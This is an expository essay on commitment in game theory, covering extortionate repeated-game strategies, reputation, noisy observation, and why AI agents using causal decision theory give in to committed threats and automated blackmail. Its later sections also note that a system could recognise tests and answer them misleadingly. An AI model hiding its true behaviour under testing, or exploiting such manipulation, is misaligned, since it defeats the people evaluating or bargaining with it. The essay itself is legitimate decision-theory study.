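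### Taking more than half in a repeated game

Arbital treats the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma as an ultimatum game too. In each round, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. The players don't know when the game will end. The leader announces that she will cooperate in two rounds out of three as long as the follower always cooperates, but will defect forever if he defects even once.

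| Payoffs over three rounds | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both always defect | 3 | 3 |
| Both always cooperate | 6 | 6 |
| The follower accepts the leader's rule | 7 | 4 |

The follower accepts because 4 is better than 3, provided he cares enough about the future. If the leader cooperates twice and then defects, the follower is most tempted to defect in the second round, when defecting would get him 3 at once and cooperating would leave him with nothing in the next round. He resists as long as he values a payoff in the next round at least about 83% as much as the same payoff now.

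The leader could be greedier with a very patient follower. His security level is 1 per round, so she needs to cooperate only slightly more than half the time. That would give her almost 7.5 per three rounds and leave him just over 3.

The leader could take everything if she had a worse punishment available. Arbital adds a button to a single round of the game, and pressing it costs both players 100. The follower moves first, and the leader is sure to defect if he cooperates and to press the button if he does anything else. He cooperates and gets 0, while she gets 3. The button has lowered his security level from 1 to −100. Bargainers can sometimes find such a punishment in a separate matter, as in Schelling's example of the two linked projects. If both players want the same outcome in one game, either can threaten to spoil it unless the other gives way in a second game.

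Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found rules that take an unequal share without any announced schedule. They use the payoffs 5 for defecting alone, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. The leader looks only at the previous round and cooperates with a fixed probability:

- 11/13 if both cooperated
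- 1/2 if she cooperated and he defected
- 7/26 if she defected and he cooperated
- 0 if both defected

With these probabilities, the players' long-run average payoffs satisfy

leader's payoff − 1 = 3 × (follower's payoff − 1)

whatever the follower does. Since each would get 1 from constant defection, the leader's surplus is always three times his. Press and Dyson call this multiple the extortion factor. He can raise his own payoff only by raising hers three times as much, and he does best by always cooperating. The leader can choose other probabilities to enforce a different factor.

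| Extortion factor | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 |
| 20 | 4.23 | 1.16 |
| Limit | 4.33 | 1.00 |

A factor of 1 is fair, and tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is one strategy that enforces it. The leader's payoff can approach 4⅓ but not reach it, because at that limit the follower would get only his security level and have no reason to cooperate.

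Press and Dyson distinguish two kinds of follower. One simply adjusts his play to raise his own score. In their simulations, such a follower always ended up cooperating fully with an extortionate leader, though they did not prove that he always would. Against him, they say, the leader should leave her strategy in place and go to lunch. The other kind of follower realises that she might change her strategy, so he may refuse to cooperate, which lowers both their scores, in the hope that she will ask for less. But if she really has gone to lunch, her absence commits her to the strategy, so he gains nothing by resisting.

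A rule that takes the most from a best-responder may do badly against players who don't best-respond. Extortion, for example, works less well against other extortioners. If two players each insist on a surplus three times the other's, both conditions can hold only if neither has any surplus. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) finds that such strategies are not evolutionarily stable and evolve into less coercive ones. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of computer tournaments and found none that did well in every kind.

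### Reputation as a substitute for commitment

A leader who cannot bind herself may still get most of the benefit of commitment if she will face many similar situations. For this reason, Schelling recommends breaking a large threat into small ones. A recipient may not believe a donor's threat to end all foreign aid over misused funds, because carrying it out would so obviously hurt both sides. If the donor instead threatens a small cut for each small misuse, it has a reason to make the first few cuts as a lesson, and the recipient learns to expect the rest.

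*Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) presents the standard example, in which a chain store faces one potential rival after another. Suppose the store earns 2 whenever a rival stays out. If a rival enters and the store fights, each loses 1. If the store shares the market instead, it earns 0 and the rival earns 1.

If everyone knows how many rivals there will be, backward induction predicts that all of them will enter. The store has no reason to fight the last one, because there are no later rivals to deter. The last rival will therefore enter whatever happened before, so the store has no reason to fight the second-to-last one either, and so on back to the first. Selten called this the chain-store paradox in 1978. Even if the store had fought the first 100 of 1,000 rivals, backward induction would still predict that it won't fight the next one.

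The prediction changes if rivals think there is a small chance that the store is of a type that always fights, as David Kreps, Robert Wilson, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts assumed in 1982. An ordinary store then has a reason to imitate that type. Rivals stay out until near the end, and the length of that final stage doesn't depend on the total number of rivals.

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, prove a more general result for a long-lived player. Suppose her opponents give any positive probability to her always playing the action she would most like to commit to. Then, as she becomes more patient, a lower bound on her payoff in every Nash equilibrium approaches her payoff from that commitment.

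Suppose a chain store's rivals initially believe there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it always fights entry. A rival enters only if he thinks the chance of a fight is no more than one half. If he enters and the store fights, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability that it always fights, because an always-fighting store was certain to fight. Ten doublings would take that probability above 1, which is impossible, so a store that always fights will face at most nine entries.

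The store therefore loses 1 at most nine times and earns 2 in every other period. Even if all nine entries come at the start, its average payoff is at least 1.74 if it values each period at 99% of the one before, and at least 1.97 at 99.9%. An ordinary store could always choose to fight, so no equilibrium can give it less than this. It only has to convince potential entrants that it will fight the next one, not that it is truly bound to fight.

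These rivals each play once, so they care only about what the store will do next. A follower who stays in the game may also worry about what the leader will do after he gives in. In Wolitzky's example, the follower suspects that the leader will behave well until he cooperates and then turn on him. She can't disprove this by behaving well beforehand, however long she does so. She can overcome the problem if he thinks she may be a type that punishes him whenever he fails to give his best response, because refusing to cooperate then risks punishment too.

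According to *Competition, Reputation, and Market Power*, earlier work had shown that a sufficiently patient player facing one long-lived opponent can get close to the highest payoff possible while leaving the opponent his security level. A committed response rule can reach the same bound. The paper finds that several competing long-lived opponents can severely limit the player's ability to approach it.

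A leader can also lose her reputation over time. If followers see her actions only imperfectly, she can occasionally cheat without losing much of their trust. Wolitzky describes a 2004 result by Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson in which these lapses add up and eventually destroy the reputation, although a patient leader has by then gained most of the benefit. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) studies relationships that the players' own actions can end permanently. In such relationships, reputation may be useless even to a patient leader whose every action is visible, because she may have to accept lower payoffs for several rounds to build it, and the relationship may end first.

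## What the leader must be able to show and know

The calculations so far assume that the follower sees the leader's commitment exactly and at no cost, that the leader cannot change it, and that she knows what the follower wants and how he chooses. Real leaders only partly meet these conditions. Some small failures barely reduce the leader's gain, while others can eliminate it.

### When the follower may misread the move

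Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked whether moving first still pays when the follower observes the move with slight error. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computes every equilibrium of Bagwell's example. We can read the example as a small version of von Stackelberg's market, in which the leader chooses a large or medium output and the follower a small or medium one. The leader's payoff is listed first.

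| | Small | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| **Large** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Medium** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Medium gives the leader one unit more than Large whatever the follower does, so if they choose at the same time, both choose Medium and each get 4. If the follower sees her output exactly before he chooses, she chooses Large, he replies with Small, and she gets 5.

Now suppose he receives a report of her output that is wrong 1% of the time. There is then no equilibrium in which she always chooses Large. If he were certain that she would choose Large, he would plan to choose Small, and if the report showed Medium, he would attribute it to error and still choose Small. She could therefore switch to Medium without changing his reply and get 6 instead of 5.

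There is always an equilibrium in which she chooses Medium, however. He expects Medium, so he treats any report of Large as an error and chooses Medium himself. Switching to Large would therefore only lower her payoff from 4 to 3. She gets the same payoff as if he saw nothing. This holds even if the report is wrong only once in a million times, because he can be sure she did something unexpected only if the report is never wrong. Bagwell concluded that even slight noise eliminates the first mover's advantage.

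Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this is true only of equilibria without randomness. If the leader sometimes chooses Medium, a report of Medium may be correct, and the follower has a reason to pay attention to it. Let *e* be the error rate, and suppose she chooses Large with probability 1 − *e*. A report of Medium is then equally likely to be right or wrong, which leaves him indifferent between his two replies. According to the formulas in Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, he then chooses Small with probability

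(1 − 4*e*) / (2 − 4*e*)

which makes her indifferent too. With a 1% error rate, the game has three equilibria:

| Leader chooses Large | Follower chooses Small after a report of Large | Follower chooses Small after a report of Medium | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | Never | 4 |
| 1% of the time | 51% of the time | Never | 4.01 |
| 99% of the time | Always | 49% of the time | 4.99 |

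In the last of these equilibria, the leader keeps almost all of her gain. Turocy finds that it exists as long as the report is right at least three quarters of the time. At that limit she still gets 4.5.

The reply shows that the gain can survive noise, but doesn't guarantee that it will. If the follower ignores the report, the leader has no reason to choose Large, and if she never chooses Large, he is right to ignore it. Van Damme and Hurkens propose a theory of equilibrium selection that favours the equilibrium close to full commitment, and Huck and Müller's experienced laboratory subjects also ended up near it. For games with more than two players, *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that at least one outcome of the game without noise survives when the noise is small, except in games with special coincidences in the payoffs.

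The leader may not have to randomise on purpose. Suppose she intends to choose Large but slips and chooses Medium 2% of the time, while the report is wrong only 1% of the time. A report of Medium is then about twice as likely to be right as wrong, so the follower believes it and chooses Medium. Because he now responds to what she does, she has a reason to aim for Large. Private information can also restore the value of commitment, as Maggi showed in 1999 in *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information*. If the leader's best output depends on costs that only she knows, the follower cannot be certain of it in advance.

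The kind of error also matters. In Bagwell's example, either report can follow either output. Suppose instead that, in von Stackelberg's full market, the follower's reading of the leader's output is off by at most 0.1 units. If the leader makes 6 units, the follower reads something between 5.9 and 6.1 and knows the true figure is between 5.8 and 6.2. The follower's best reply is then between 2.9 and 3.1 units, whatever it had expected, so the leader earns at least 17.4 of the 18 it would earn with perfect observation. Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck (2026), in *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games*, prove a general version of this result for markets of this kind. If the largest possible error is small enough, the leader gets almost its full commitment payoff in every sequential equilibrium, which requires the follower to respond sensibly even to unexpected readings.

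A follower may also see only part of the leader's move. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, studies this case for security patrols. An attacker might be able to watch the marked cars, for example, but have to guess where the plain-clothes officers are.

### When the follower has to pay to look

In *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, Morgan and Várdy (2005) consider a follower that can pay a small fee to learn the leader's exact move. In von Stackelberg's market, any such fee, however small, removes the leader's whole gain. If the follower can predict the leader's output, it learns nothing by looking, so it saves the fee. The leader can't influence a follower that doesn't look, and it knows this, so both firms make 4 units.

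Randomising doesn't help the leader here, although it did in Bagwell's example. Suppose the follower pays to look half the time and produces 3.5 units when it doesn't look. The leader's expected profit is the average of two arch-shaped curves, one for each case, and that average is also an arch, with a single peak at about 4.8 units. The leader would therefore produce exactly that amount, and the follower could work this out and stop paying. The same reasoning applies to any other probability of looking. The leader would like to be unpredictable, so that the follower has something to learn, but it always has one output that it prefers to all others.

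Morgan and Várdy prove the same result for contests, such as two pressure groups spending money to influence a law. Their later article, *The Fragility of Commitment*, extends it to firms that compete on price.

They find the opposite when luck affects the leader's result and the follower can see that result. The second athlete in a long-jump competition sees how far the first one jumped. Even if he could predict her effort perfectly, he could not predict the distance. If the fee for learning it is small enough, he is willing to pay, and the leader keeps her full gain from commitment. A lobbyist's rival usually has no such measurement, because it can find out what the lobbyist spent but not how well the money worked until the legislature votes.

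Other changes to the assumptions restore the gain. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, lets the follower choose how precise a signal to buy, and finds an equilibrium with randomness in which commitment keeps its full value. In *The Fragility of Commitment*, the gain returns if players usually choose well but sometimes make mistakes. A leader can therefore lose more to an observation fee when the follower is perfectly rational than when the follower is fallible.

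### When the leader can change course

A follower will ignore even a visible move if the leader can take it back, and a seller may pay a third party to release a buyer from a bet. The leader and follower may also agree to cancel a commitment, and threats are the most vulnerable to this.

In the earlier example, the leader threatens to flood the market. If the rival makes 4 units anyway, both firms lose money when the leader carries out the threat. If they agree to cancel it and the leader also makes 4 units, each earns 16. A rival that foresees this will ignore the threat, so the leader must be unable to call off the punishment even with the rival's agreement.

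A commitment to a fixed output of 6 is less exposed to renegotiation. The leader expects to earn 18 and the follower 9. They might well renegotiate, because together they could earn 36 by acting as a monopolist, if the law allowed it. But the leader would agree only to a deal that gave it more than 18.

Many commitments are partial, because they rule out only some of the leader's options. *The Limits of Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) gives the example of a company with a large fishing fleet. Competitors can count the boats it sends out, but they don't know how many fish it plans to catch, so the company has committed only to an upper limit on its catch. In the paper's model, the leader first publicly chooses one set of actions from a given list of sets. Then both players choose their actions at the same time, and the leader must choose from that set. The model is the same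 as von Stackelberg's if each set contains a single action, and the same as Cournot's if the only set contains every action.

In von Stackelberg's market, the leader gains from promising a minimum output but not from promising a maximum. If it promises to make at least 6 units, it makes exactly 6, the follower makes 3, and the leader gets the full gain. If it promises to make at most 6, it can still give in to the later temptation to cut its output, so both firms make 4. A leader can therefore keep some flexibility, as long as it rules out the changes it would later want to make.

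Bizzotto and colleagues prove that partial commitment can't leave the leader worse off than its worst outcome without commitment if the available sets divide its options into separate, unbroken ranges. When there is only one equilibrium without commitment, this holds because one of the ranges contains the leader's output in that equilibrium, and the leader can get the same result by choosing that range.

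A gap in the set of outputs open to the leader can hurt it. In one example, costs per extra unit fall as output rises, and the leader has old equipment that can make up to 1/8 of a unit. It can buy new equipment, which commits it to an output above 1/8 and up to 1/3. If it doesn't, it can make up to 1/8 with the old equipment or more than 1/3 by outsourcing, but nothing in between. With no power to commit, it would make 5/11 and earn about 0.124. But if it doesn't buy the new equipment, the follower may expect it to make only 1/8 and choose a large output in response. The leader's best remaining output is then 1/8, which earns it only about 0.024. To avoid this, it buys the equipment, makes 1/3 and earns about 0.081, roughly a third less than it would with no power to commit. Full commitment would have earned it 0.4.

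### When the follower learns from a few draws

A leader who commits to a mixed strategy has to convey both her probabilities and her commitment to them. People who watch a security patrol see where the guards went on particular days and have to estimate the probabilities from that.

Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, study a follower who knows that the leader always uses the same mixture, but knows neither the mixture nor her payoffs. He therefore treats the frequencies he has seen as her probabilities. In one of their examples, the leader plays her first action with probability *p*. She gets *p* if the follower believes this probability is at most one half, and −*p* if he believes it is higher. If he could observe the probability perfectly, she would choose one half and get 0.5. But if he sees only an odd number of draws from that even mixture, the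 first action makes up more than half of them exactly half the time. She is then equally likely to get 0.5 or −0.5, so her average payoff is zero, and more observations don't improve it.

The same thing happens in Conitzer's small game, where the best commitment was an even mixture of Up and Down. The follower plays Right unless he has seen Up more than half the time. The table compares the even mixture with the mixture that is best for each number of draws.

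| Draws the follower has seen | Leader's payoff from the even mixture | Best probability of Up | Leader's payoff from that probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 0.21 | 2.16 |
| 101 | 1.5 | 0.38 | 2.37 |
| Unlimited | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The textbook commitment gives her less than the 2 she could guarantee by committing to Down alone. She does better if she moves away from the point where he would switch, and how far she should move depends on how much he has seen. As we saw earlier, such a margin also protects a leader who has slightly misjudged the follower's payoffs.

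Muthukumar and Sahai show how to construct such a commitment in larger games by adjusting the standard solution. As the number of observations grows, the margin shrinks and the leader's payoff approaches what she would get with perfect observation. They also simulated random games in which a defender protects one of five targets. The standard commitment did badly on average, while the adjusted one's shortfall roughly halved each time the number of observations quadrupled.

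A leader who commits to a single action doesn't have this problem, since every draw is the same. In zero-sum games, sampling error can help her, because a follower who misjudges her mixture can only hurt himself. In another of their examples, her expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75 if he sees only one draw. But in general she can't expect to gain much by misleading him, since they prove that any advantage from doing so disappears as he sees more draws.

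Unlike Bagwell's follower, who trusts his expectations completely and ignores the evidence, this follower has only the evidence to go on. If this follower also knew the leader's payoffs and expected her to play the even mixture, he would attribute an uneven sample to chance, and she would have the same temptation to deviate as in Bagwell's example.

### Deliberately vague commitments

A leader might also choose to reveal less than she could. *Commitments with Ambiguity* (Collina, Derr and Roth, 2024) defines an ambiguous commitment as a promise to use some mixture from a given set, without specifying which. It assumes a cautious follower, who picks the strategy with the best worst case. One of its examples shows how vagueness could benefit the leader. The leader's payoff is again listed first, and the labels are not from the paper.

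| | Safe | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 0.4 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 10, 0.4 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

The leader gains only if the follower plays Safe. If she commits to precise probabilities, at least one of Left and Right gives him 0.5 or more, so he never plays Safe. If she says nothing about her probabilities, Left and Right could each give him zero, so a cautious follower who has to pick a single action plays Safe. The leader plays Down and gets 10.

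This works only against a follower who neither randomizes nor infers the leader's choice from her payoffs. If he can toss a coin between Left and Right, he guarantees himself 0.5 on average, which is better than Safe. If he knows her payoffs, he could also work out which option she would want to use, as the follower in Bizzotto and colleagues' model does. Here, he would see that only Down can ever give her anything, and play Right.

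### When the leader misjudges the follower

Even if the follower sees a commitment perfectly and knows it is final, the leader still has to predict his reply. In Bagwell's game without noise, Large gives her 5 if he replies with Small but only 3 if he replies with Medium. Medium gives her at least 4. If she thinks he will best-respond with probability *h* and otherwise choose Medium, Large is better only if *h* is above one half. She has to rule out both that he doesn't best-respond and that his payoffs differ from those in the table, because either could lead him to choose Medium.

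The follower can exploit her dependence on this information. Suppose he convinces her that he prefers Medium whatever she does. Her best commitment is then Medium, which doubles his payoff from 2 to 4 and leaves her with 4, so she gains nothing by leading. He doesn't have to act against his interests, because Medium is his best response to Medium.

*Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) studies how far a follower can manipulate a leader by faking his payoffs. It builds on a 2021 theorem about a leader who commits optimally against the payoffs the follower appears to have. According to the theorem, the follower can use suitable false payoffs to bring about any combination of a leader's mixture and a reply that gives the leader at least her security level, the payoff she can guarantee herself. He behaves as if he preferred the reply that hurts her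 most unless she uses the mixture he wants, which works like a threat.

In Conitzer's game, the leader's security level is 1. The follower does best by pretending that he will play Right only if she is virtually certain to play Down. She then commits to Down and gets 2, instead of the 2.5 she would have got from her best mixture, while his payoff rises from 0.5 to 1. She still gains by leading, but he recovers everything he would have lost under that mixture.

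Chen and colleagues show that a follower can learn how best to deceive the leader without knowing the leader's payoffs at the start. He reports one set of false payoffs after another, observes which commitment the leader considers best against each, and works out which false payoffs would benefit him most. The number of attempts grows only moderately with the size of the game. The method assumes that the leader treats each attempt as coming from a new follower, which is plausible on an online platform where one person can open many accounts. The follower is also hard to catch because he always acts consistently with the payoffs he has reported. Earlier work that they cite found that designing the best defence is NP-hard even for a leader who knows about the danger.

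But the follower has to be able to keep up the pretence. If the leader in Bagwell's game doubts him and commits to Large, the follower gets 1 by sticking to Medium and 2 by giving in. A follower who always chooses what gives him the most from that point on will give in and reveal his real preferences. A leader who can test the follower at little loss before the stakes are high is therefore harder to fool, unless the follower expects the test and is willing to accept a lower payoff to keep his false reputation.

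### What readable code would change

If the leader is a computer program whose source code the follower can read, the follower can see the exact mixture instead of estimating it from past draws. He can also check how the program would respond to actions that nobody has tried yet. In Conitzer's game, this would raise the leader's payoff by about a third of a unit if the follower would otherwise see only nine draws. As with the coin toss earlier, however, the code must not let him predict the draw itself.

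The follower also needs to know that the program he has read is the one that will run. If the published version might be out of date or fake, it resembles the unreliable report in Bagwell's game, and a follower with firm expectations may disregard it. Reading a long program takes effort, so Morgan and Várdy's argument applies if he thinks he already knows what it will do. Even after publishing the code, the owner could replace it once the follower has chosen, unless someone else controls the machine or the owner would lose too much by making the change.

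A published specification can tell a leader how the follower's system is supposed to make decisions. It usually won't contain the system's reservation price in a particular negotiation, since that depends on the person it represents and the instructions it has received. The system may also fail to follow its specification. Access to the system would let the leader test its replies to many possible commitments, though the replies could still mislead her if the system recognised the tests.

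Readable code can also help the follower. In Bagwell's game, a programmer could write a follower that always chooses Medium and let the leader inspect it. If she believes this program will run, she chooses Medium, and the follower gets 4 without misrepresenting its payoffs. Reading the follower's code therefore benefits a leader only if the follower is programmed to best-respond to whatever she has done.

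## Why an AI that reasons causally is the follower a leader wants

An AI that follows causal decision theory best-responds to whatever the leader has already done. The argument that this makes it an ideal follower has five steps:

1. The leader makes her commitment, and the AI observes it, before the AI chooses.
2. Causal decision theory holds fixed whatever the AI's act cannot affect, and this includes the commitment.
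3. The AI therefore gives its best response, however the commitment came about.
4. A rival who knows this can work out the response in advance.
5. The rival therefore only has to find the commitment that gives her the most, with no risk that the AI will refuse.

The philosopher David Lewis's 1981 version of causal decision theory shows why the history of the commitment makes no difference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the agent considers different hypotheses *K* about how the things it cares about depend on its present acts. The expected utility of an act *A* is then

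EU(*A*) = Σ *P*(*K*) × *U*(*K* and *A*)

Suppose an AI is selling the house in Schelling's example for an owner who would accept as little as $15,500, and it cares only about the owner's financial gain. The buyer has bound herself to pay no more than $15,501. This limit holds under every hypothesis the AI still considers possible, so selling gains the owner $1 and keeping the house gains nothing. The AI may suspect that she chose the limit because she expected it to give in, but this doesn't change either amount, so it sells.

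A human seller might keep the house out of spite. Suppose the buyer is sure that a human would accept $16,000 but thinks he would refuse $15,501 with probability *r*. The lower offer is better for her only if *r* is below about 11%. With the AI, *r* is zero, so she can take all but a dollar of the surplus.

In *The Commitment Races problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) calls agents with this weakness both "bullies" and "cowards". These agents choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether someone's past malice created their present options. They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, but they also adapt to whatever incentives others have set up. The AI that sells the house for a gain of $1 would make the same harsh offer if it were the buyer.

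### The automated blackmailer

Arbital gives an example in which two enemies share a secret that would greatly harm both if it came out. One of them sets up a mechanism that will automatically publish the secret unless the other pays 10 bitcoins. According to Arbital, the standard answer in economics, which comes from causal decision theory, is that a rational target pays.

Arbital doesn't say how great the harm is, so suppose that publication would be as bad for each side as losing 100 bitcoins and that the target is an AI. The enemy's payoff comes first.

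| | AI pays | AI refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Enemy builds the mechanism** | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |
| **Enemy does nothing** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Once the mechanism is running, the AI can choose only between losing 10 and losing 100. It would have preferred an outcome in the bottom row, but nothing it does now can bring one about, so it chooses to lose 10.

The enemy also has a lot to lose, because he can't stop the mechanism if the AI refuses. If he thinks the AI will pay with probability *h*, he expects 10*h* − 100(1 − *h*) from building the mechanism, which is positive only if *h* is above about 91%. He would leave a target alone if he thought it had a one in five chance of refusing out of anger. A causal AI with these payoffs is certain to pay, and the mechanism is worth building because the enemy knows this.

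In general, if the enemy demands *D* and would lose *H* from a refusal, he needs *h* to be above

*H* / (*H* + *D*)

The size of the demand relative to the threatened damage varies widely between two similar examples. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) imagine an AI that has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher with its source code can release a virus that will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million within a day. In *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a blackmailer demands $1,000, and her program will do $1,000,000 of damage to each side if the target refuses.

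| Example | Demand | Blackmailer's loss if the target refuses | Certainty the blackmailer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbital, with the loss assumed above | 10 bitcoins | 100 bitcoins | 91% |
| Soares and Fallenstein | $100 million | $150 million | 60% |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 99.9% |

In the last case, a target is worth threatening only if it is very predictable. Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmailer is a perfect predictor who runs the program only if she foresees that the target will pay.

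Arbital's enemy could also demand more. The AI would pay anything below 100 bitcoins, because it would lose 100 by refusing. If the enemy demanded 99, he would need to be only slightly more than 50% sure that the AI would pay. The mechanism must also reliably keep the secret after payment, or the AI would gain nothing by paying.

Stuart Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation* points out that a blackmailer only has to commit credibly to carrying out his threat, so the enemy doesn't need to be especially clever.

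Philosophers disagree about whether the target makes a mistake by paying. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once. He says that of course they should pay, since not being blackmailed is no longer an option. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a similar defence of causal decision theory in another puzzle. Under that theory, whether an act is rational depends on the agent's present circumstances, even if the agent should have prepared differently. A causal AI would pay beforehand for a way to bind itself to refuse, but if it hasn't, the enemy profits whichever side of the debate is right.

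### Evidential and policy-level followers

Other kinds of agent also give in to the blackmailer. Evidential decision theory, the main rival to the causal theory, recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, express the difference in two formulas for the value of an act *a*:

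- causal: E[*U* | do(*A* = *a*), observations]
- evidential: E[*U* | *A* = *a*, observations]

With "do", the agent imagines changing its act while everything the act doesn't cause stays the same. Without it, the agent also considers what the act would reveal about the rest of the world. The two formulas usually agree. If the AI can already see the mechanism running, its choice reveals nothing more about whether the enemy built one. Under either formula, the AI compares a loss of 10 with a loss of 100, so it pays.

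An agent can refuse if it reasons at the level of policies. It chooses the general rule that would have the best results if others could predict it, then follows that rule whatever it observes. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes one version, functional decision theory, in which the agent asks which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome.

An enemy who predicts the AI perfectly will threaten it if its rule is to pay, and it will lose 10. If its rule is to refuse, he will never build the mechanism, so the policy-level AI adopts that rule. But if he would have built the mechanism whatever he predicted, refusing prevents nothing and loses the AI 100, so the policy-level AI pays too.

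The weakness therefore comes from updating on the commitment and then choosing the best act available. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points out that every theory that updates this way has an "updateless" version, which makes the choices the agent's past self would have committed to. Soares and Fallenstein find that an agent using the updateless version of causal decision theory refuses to pay their researcher. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* objects that functional decision theory sometimes recommends an option that is certain to be worse than another. Critics have in mind choices like paying $1,000,000 in damages to avoid a $1,000 demand.

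Causal reasoning even protects an AI from one form of extortion. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, the stock-trading AI thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts whether the AI would pay $100 million after receiving a letter from the researcher. The researcher sends the letter only if there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or there is a scandal and the AI would refuse. The letter explains this procedure and asks for the $100 million.

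An evidential AI that receives the letter reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal, and if it refuses, there is one. It would rather lose $100 million than $150 million, so it pays. Because it would pay, it gets the letter whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time. Its expected loss is $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for an AI that refuses. A causal AI refuses because paying can't affect whether the scandal is real. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, which tells the story with termites instead of a scandal, notes that nobody would target causal agents this way.

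The causal and evidential theories agree again in Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A selfish driver who is very good at detecting lies finds a traveller dying in the desert. He offers a ride to town if the traveller will pay $1,000 on arrival. The traveller is selfish too, and the driver can't enforce the promise, so once in town the traveller gains nothing by paying. The table compares the three kinds of agent.

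| Situation | Causal | Evidential | Policy-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| An enemy who predicts replies well has made a threat | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| The scandal letter has arrived | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |
| The driver has brought the traveller to town | Keeps the $1,000 | Keeps the $1,000 | Pays |

### What it means to be first

The argument assumes that the leader commits before the AI chooses. As we saw earlier, the order in which the players act in time doesn't determine who counts as the first mover. Kokotajlo makes the same point about his agents, which give in to any commitment they know about when they choose.

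The ultimatum game shows how causal reasoning can reverse the usual roles of leader and follower. A proposer splitting $10 with a causal responder can offer $1 and keep $9, because the responder does better by accepting $1 than by getting nothing. But suppose the proposer is causal and knows that the responder will reject anything less than $9. Arbital points out that the proposer then does best to offer $9 and keep $1. The proposer still acts first, but has to adapt to the responder's rule, which is already fixed.

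A party can even lead without showing the other side anything, if the other side is good enough at prediction. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, due to Vladimir Slepnev, in which a human and an AI each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the dollar amount they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

The AI can simulate the human perfectly, while the human only has heard that the AI is a very powerful predictor and can't simulate it. The human reasons that the AI will foresee whatever number they choose and respond as well as it can, so they write 9. The AI predicts this and writes 1, because it would get nothing by writing 2 or more.

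The AI's ability to predict the human replaces the visible commitment that Schelling's bargainers relied on. The human doesn't need to swear an oath or publish any code, because the AI works out their choice and then treats it as fixed. If the AI couldn't predict the human, writing 9 would be a gamble, because the human would get nothing if the AI wrote 5.

The AI in this example uses updateless decision theory rather than causal reasoning. This version of the theory searches for mathematical proofs of what each policy would lead to. It refuses to pay blackmailers who predict its reply, but still ends up with $1 in Slepnev's game because it finds the human's 9 already settled. Soares and Fallenstein regard this result as unsatisfactory and as a sign that the theory is incomplete. Arbital similarly admits that the formal theories written down so far would give in to a sufficiently clever blackmailer.

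A better predictor can therefore end up as the follower, whichever of these theories it uses. An AI company that makes its system better at modeling other people may improve those people's position as well as its own.

### What the leader still has to know

If a leader knows that an AI follows causal decision theory, she can predict its choices from its wants and beliefs, but she needs to know those too.

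Schwarz points out that designers could make an agent resist blackmail by changing what it cares about rather than its decision theory. A causal agent with enough pride or a vengeful streak would rather see both itself and the blackmailer ruined than pay, so refusing is its best response.

Suppose Arbital's enemy knows that the AI is causal but not how much it dislikes giving in. Let *v* be the value in bitcoins that it places on standing firm. It pays a demand of *D* only if *D* + *v* is less than 100. If the enemy thinks *v* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the probability of a refusal is *D*/100. His expected payoff from making the threat is

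*D* × (1 − *D*/100) − 100 × *D*/100 = −*D*²/100

This is negative for every demand he could make, so he does best not to build the mechanism, even though he knows the AI's decision theory. But if he can rule out any *v* above 50, he can safely demand just under 50. Uncertainty about the AI's payoffs deters him only if it includes a real chance that the AI would refuse the demand he would make.

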